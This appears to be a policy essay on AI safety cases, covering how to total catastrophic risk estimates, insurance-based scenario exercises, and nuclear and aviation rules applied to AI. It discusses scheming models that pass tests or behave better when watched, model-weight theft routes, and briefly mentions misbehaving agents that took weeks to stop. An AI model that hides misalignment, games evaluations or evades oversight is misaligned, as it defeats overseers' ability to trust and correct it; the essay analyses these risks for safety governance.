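The developer has cut the total risk at least sevenfold, but the model still fails. Misuse, the best-mitigated risk, would pass easily by itself. Deleting the catch-all term wouldn't be enough to pass, because the listed scenarios alone add up to 0.55%. Perfect filters wouldn't be enough either, because the total would still be between 0.45% and 0.85% with no misuse risk.

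A company that judged each risk separately would have approved this model. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing frameworks mostly treat risks separately, and that rules for adding them up are often absent or implicit.

A cautious developer compares the upper end of its risk estimate with the threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system with a risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. But if the score could be off by 0.1, the true risk might be as high as 0.28, which is over the threshold. The safety margin in the EU's code of practice is meant for cases like this.

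In a real ledger, every line would have a range. If several of the estimates assume that the model isn't hiding its abilities, they could easily all be too low together. Adding up the upper ends of the ranges would then be less pessimistic than it would be if the errors were independent.

The ledger also counts every catastrophe equally. Clymer and colleagues recommend a stricter limit for worse harms, so a developer who followed their advice would keep a separate ledger for the worst outcomes.

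### Who accepts the remainder?

In Britain, risk owners use the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") to decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more to reduce it. They may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases the problem that an existential harm looks infinitely severe. It's hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no amount of spending to make it less likely is disproportionate. With a limit on the harm's probability, the owner could at least stop once the probability fell below that limit.

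Owners in other industries don't choose that limit. The FAA sets it for American aviation. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

The limit in the ledger should apply to the model's whole risk. An AI developer might prefer to limit only the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could then climb unnoticed, since each new model adds only a little to a rising baseline.

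A company's board can accept a risk to the company's money, but it is much less clear that it can accept a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe on behalf of people who have never used its products. Nobody at the company should be able to sign off on the total risk in this ledger. If the company expects a government to deal with the theft of its model weights, the ledger should name the agency.

### The evidence behind 0.25%

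The risk estimate for undetected misalignment is the hardest to justify. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked what a company would need in order to keep existential risk below 0.25% once its AI outperformed top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. One of the main obstacles is scheming, or covert misalignment. Greenblatt gave perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out well enough to bring the chance of scheming down to about 3%.

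Lowering the estimated chance that the model is unsafe from 3% to 0.25% takes further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. A 3% chance means odds of 3 to 97. Such evidence changes the odds to 3 to 1,261 (97 × 13), or a chance of about 0.24%.

If a safe model always passes a certain test and a scheming model passes half the time, four independent passes favour safety 16 to 1. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that a scheming model can recognise and pass every test of this kind, no number of passes can favour safety by more than 10 to 1, and the estimate never falls below about 0.3%.

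Greenblatt would also accept evidence that the company could keep a scheming model under control, but saw perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not get a tenfold improvement from such evidence without becoming uncompetitive.

These are one researcher's judgements about systems that didn't exist at the time. The calculation also treats a scheming model that nobody controls as a catastrophe. If only one in four such models would cause a catastrophe, evidence favouring safety by about 3 to 1 would be enough. But Greenblatt's limit covers the company's whole lifetime, so it is much stricter than a limit of 0.25% a year.

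Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead without evidence this strong, and so thinks analysing the risk is often more useful than trying to prove safety. Greenblatt is especially wary of tests that could go into a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's actions if they were bad. Feakins and colleagues see this as a criticism of badly made safety cases, since a proper one collects evidence about risk throughout development.

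The ledger can serve both purposes. A developer that can't justify 0.25% can enter 3% and report that the model is far over the limit. It can also commit in writing, before testing, to raising the figure if it gets certain results.

### Insurers and imaginary disasters

The ledger contains probabilities but no estimate of how much harm each scenario would do. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest that the US government ask insurers for such an estimate.

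The model for accounting for risk that a safety case cannot reduce is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which American insurers and the government share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack, and insurers estimate their total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

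All but the smallest relevant insurers must take part in the programme, and at least 90% respond. It costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The theory behind it is in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which argues that analysts tend to infer future risks from past experience, so somebody has to generate new catastrophe scenarios systematically before underwriters can assess them.

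If the government writes the scenario, no insurer can drop an unrecoverable one for being far-fetched or impossible to stop. But the insurers estimate the losses on the assumption that the attack happens, so the developer would still need to get its probability from somewhere else. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to play down the least plausible catastrophes, but a loss estimate can't do that by itself, because a very unlikely disaster may cost more than a likely one.

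Insurers would also struggle most with the largest harms. They can value a ruined data centre, but a price for human extinction would mean very little because nobody would be left to make a claim. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger other catastrophes. EconoFact reports that insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data on AI incidents. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

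The exercise is still possible, because an insurer can estimate a loss that it would refuse to cover. It would probably be most useful for disasters that resemble ones insurers already study, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

### Do the borrowed rules work for AI?

An AI developer could copy the rule that makes American chemical plants describe a worst-case release without relying on their alarms or shut-off systems. It would describe what its model could do if someone stole the weights and removed the refusal training. It would also describe what a misaligned model could do with all the access the company gives it and no monitoring. Like the plants, the developer wouldn't have to give a cause or probability for a scenario, so it couldn't omit one merely because it had no defence against it.

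The comparison does not hold for the size of the harm. A tank holds a known amount of chlorine, which limits how far a dangerous cloud can spread, but nothing similar limits what people might do with a stolen model. Tests can also understate the model's abilities because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, testers may give it less computing power or worse tools than later users will. The developer would have to revise its worst case whenever better tools appeared, even if the model stayed the same. Even with those revisions, this is the easiest of the rules to adopt, and developers could start now.

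Nuclear regulators demand more proof when nobody could limit an accident's consequences, and they prefer proof that the accident is physically impossible. AI developers can sometimes make part of such an argument. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out of the building carries one megabyte a second, copying them out takes about 23 days. A thief could save time by compressing the weights but couldn't speed up the connection.

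Even so, a slow theft of the model weights succeeds if nobody notices it, and OpenAI took more than 23 days to stop its misbehaving agents in 2026. An employee could also carry the weights out on a drive. The developer would have to block these routes before it could call the theft practically eliminated.

Nobody has a physical argument that rules out hidden misalignment, so a developer would have to show that it was extremely unlikely, using several kinds of evidence that don't share a flaw. Engineers can do this for a reactor vessel partly because steel has the same properties whether or not it is being inspected. An AI model might behave better when it is being tested, which could make all the evidence misleading at once.

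A nuclear designer who can't show that such an accident is practically eliminated has to change the design. If AI developers adopted this rule along with its terminology, some would have to restrict their most capable models or not build them.

The aviation rule for parts with no meaningful failure rate is more flexible, since prescribed standards and a declaration can replace a number. Feakins and colleagues describe a related tool from other industries, the safety integrity level. Engineers work out how much risk reduction a system needs, then choose the level that will provide it. Feakins and colleagues see a possible counterpart in the safety levels that AI companies already use. For misalignment, an AI standard might require a complete record of how the developer trained the model, and new tests after a fixed period even if nothing seemed wrong.

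Such standards depend on experience that AI developers don't have. Engineers have studied for decades how cracks grow in metal, but nobody has comparable evidence about which training practices prevent scheming. Ziosi and colleagues find that some AI safeguards have no sustained record of use in real conditions. An engine part may stay in production for many years, while a company may replace its best model within months, before anyone has learned much about how it fails.

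AI developers could immediately adopt the duty to declare. A developer with no basis for estimating a risk could write "no defensible estimate" on that risk's line of the ledger. It should then call the sum of the other lines a subtotal.

### Are weak numbers worse than none?

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores, though easier to compare and add up, can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. The invented ledger has this problem because cutting every figure by a quarter would bring the lower end of the total below the limit, and nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

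A developer making a safety case is supposed to show that the risk is acceptable, so the ledger doesn't have to prove that the model is too dangerous, which it can't do. If every figure might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about 0.2% to about 3%. That range doesn't show that the risk is below 0.5%. The uncertainty is a reason to wait or gather more evidence, and it would remain if the developer removed the numbers.

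Rough numbers can sometimes support a comparison even when the total is very uncertain. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) compares a warehouse-robot scenario with a banking-agent scenario. Allowing for uncertainty widened the range of possible risk but did not change which scenario was riskier. But in the invented ledger, the risk from unlisted scenarios could be the largest of the four or tied for the smallest, so the developer can't tell whether it should be the first priority.

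The more serious worry is that a developer who knows the limit will adjust uncertain estimates until the total falls within it. Replacing numbers with words like "low" doesn't solve this, since a developer can stretch their meaning too. It would help if outsiders made some of the estimates without seeing the total. The developer could also publish its limit before filling in the ledger and keep every earlier version of the ledger, so that readers can see which figures changed shortly before a release and ask what new evidence justified the change.
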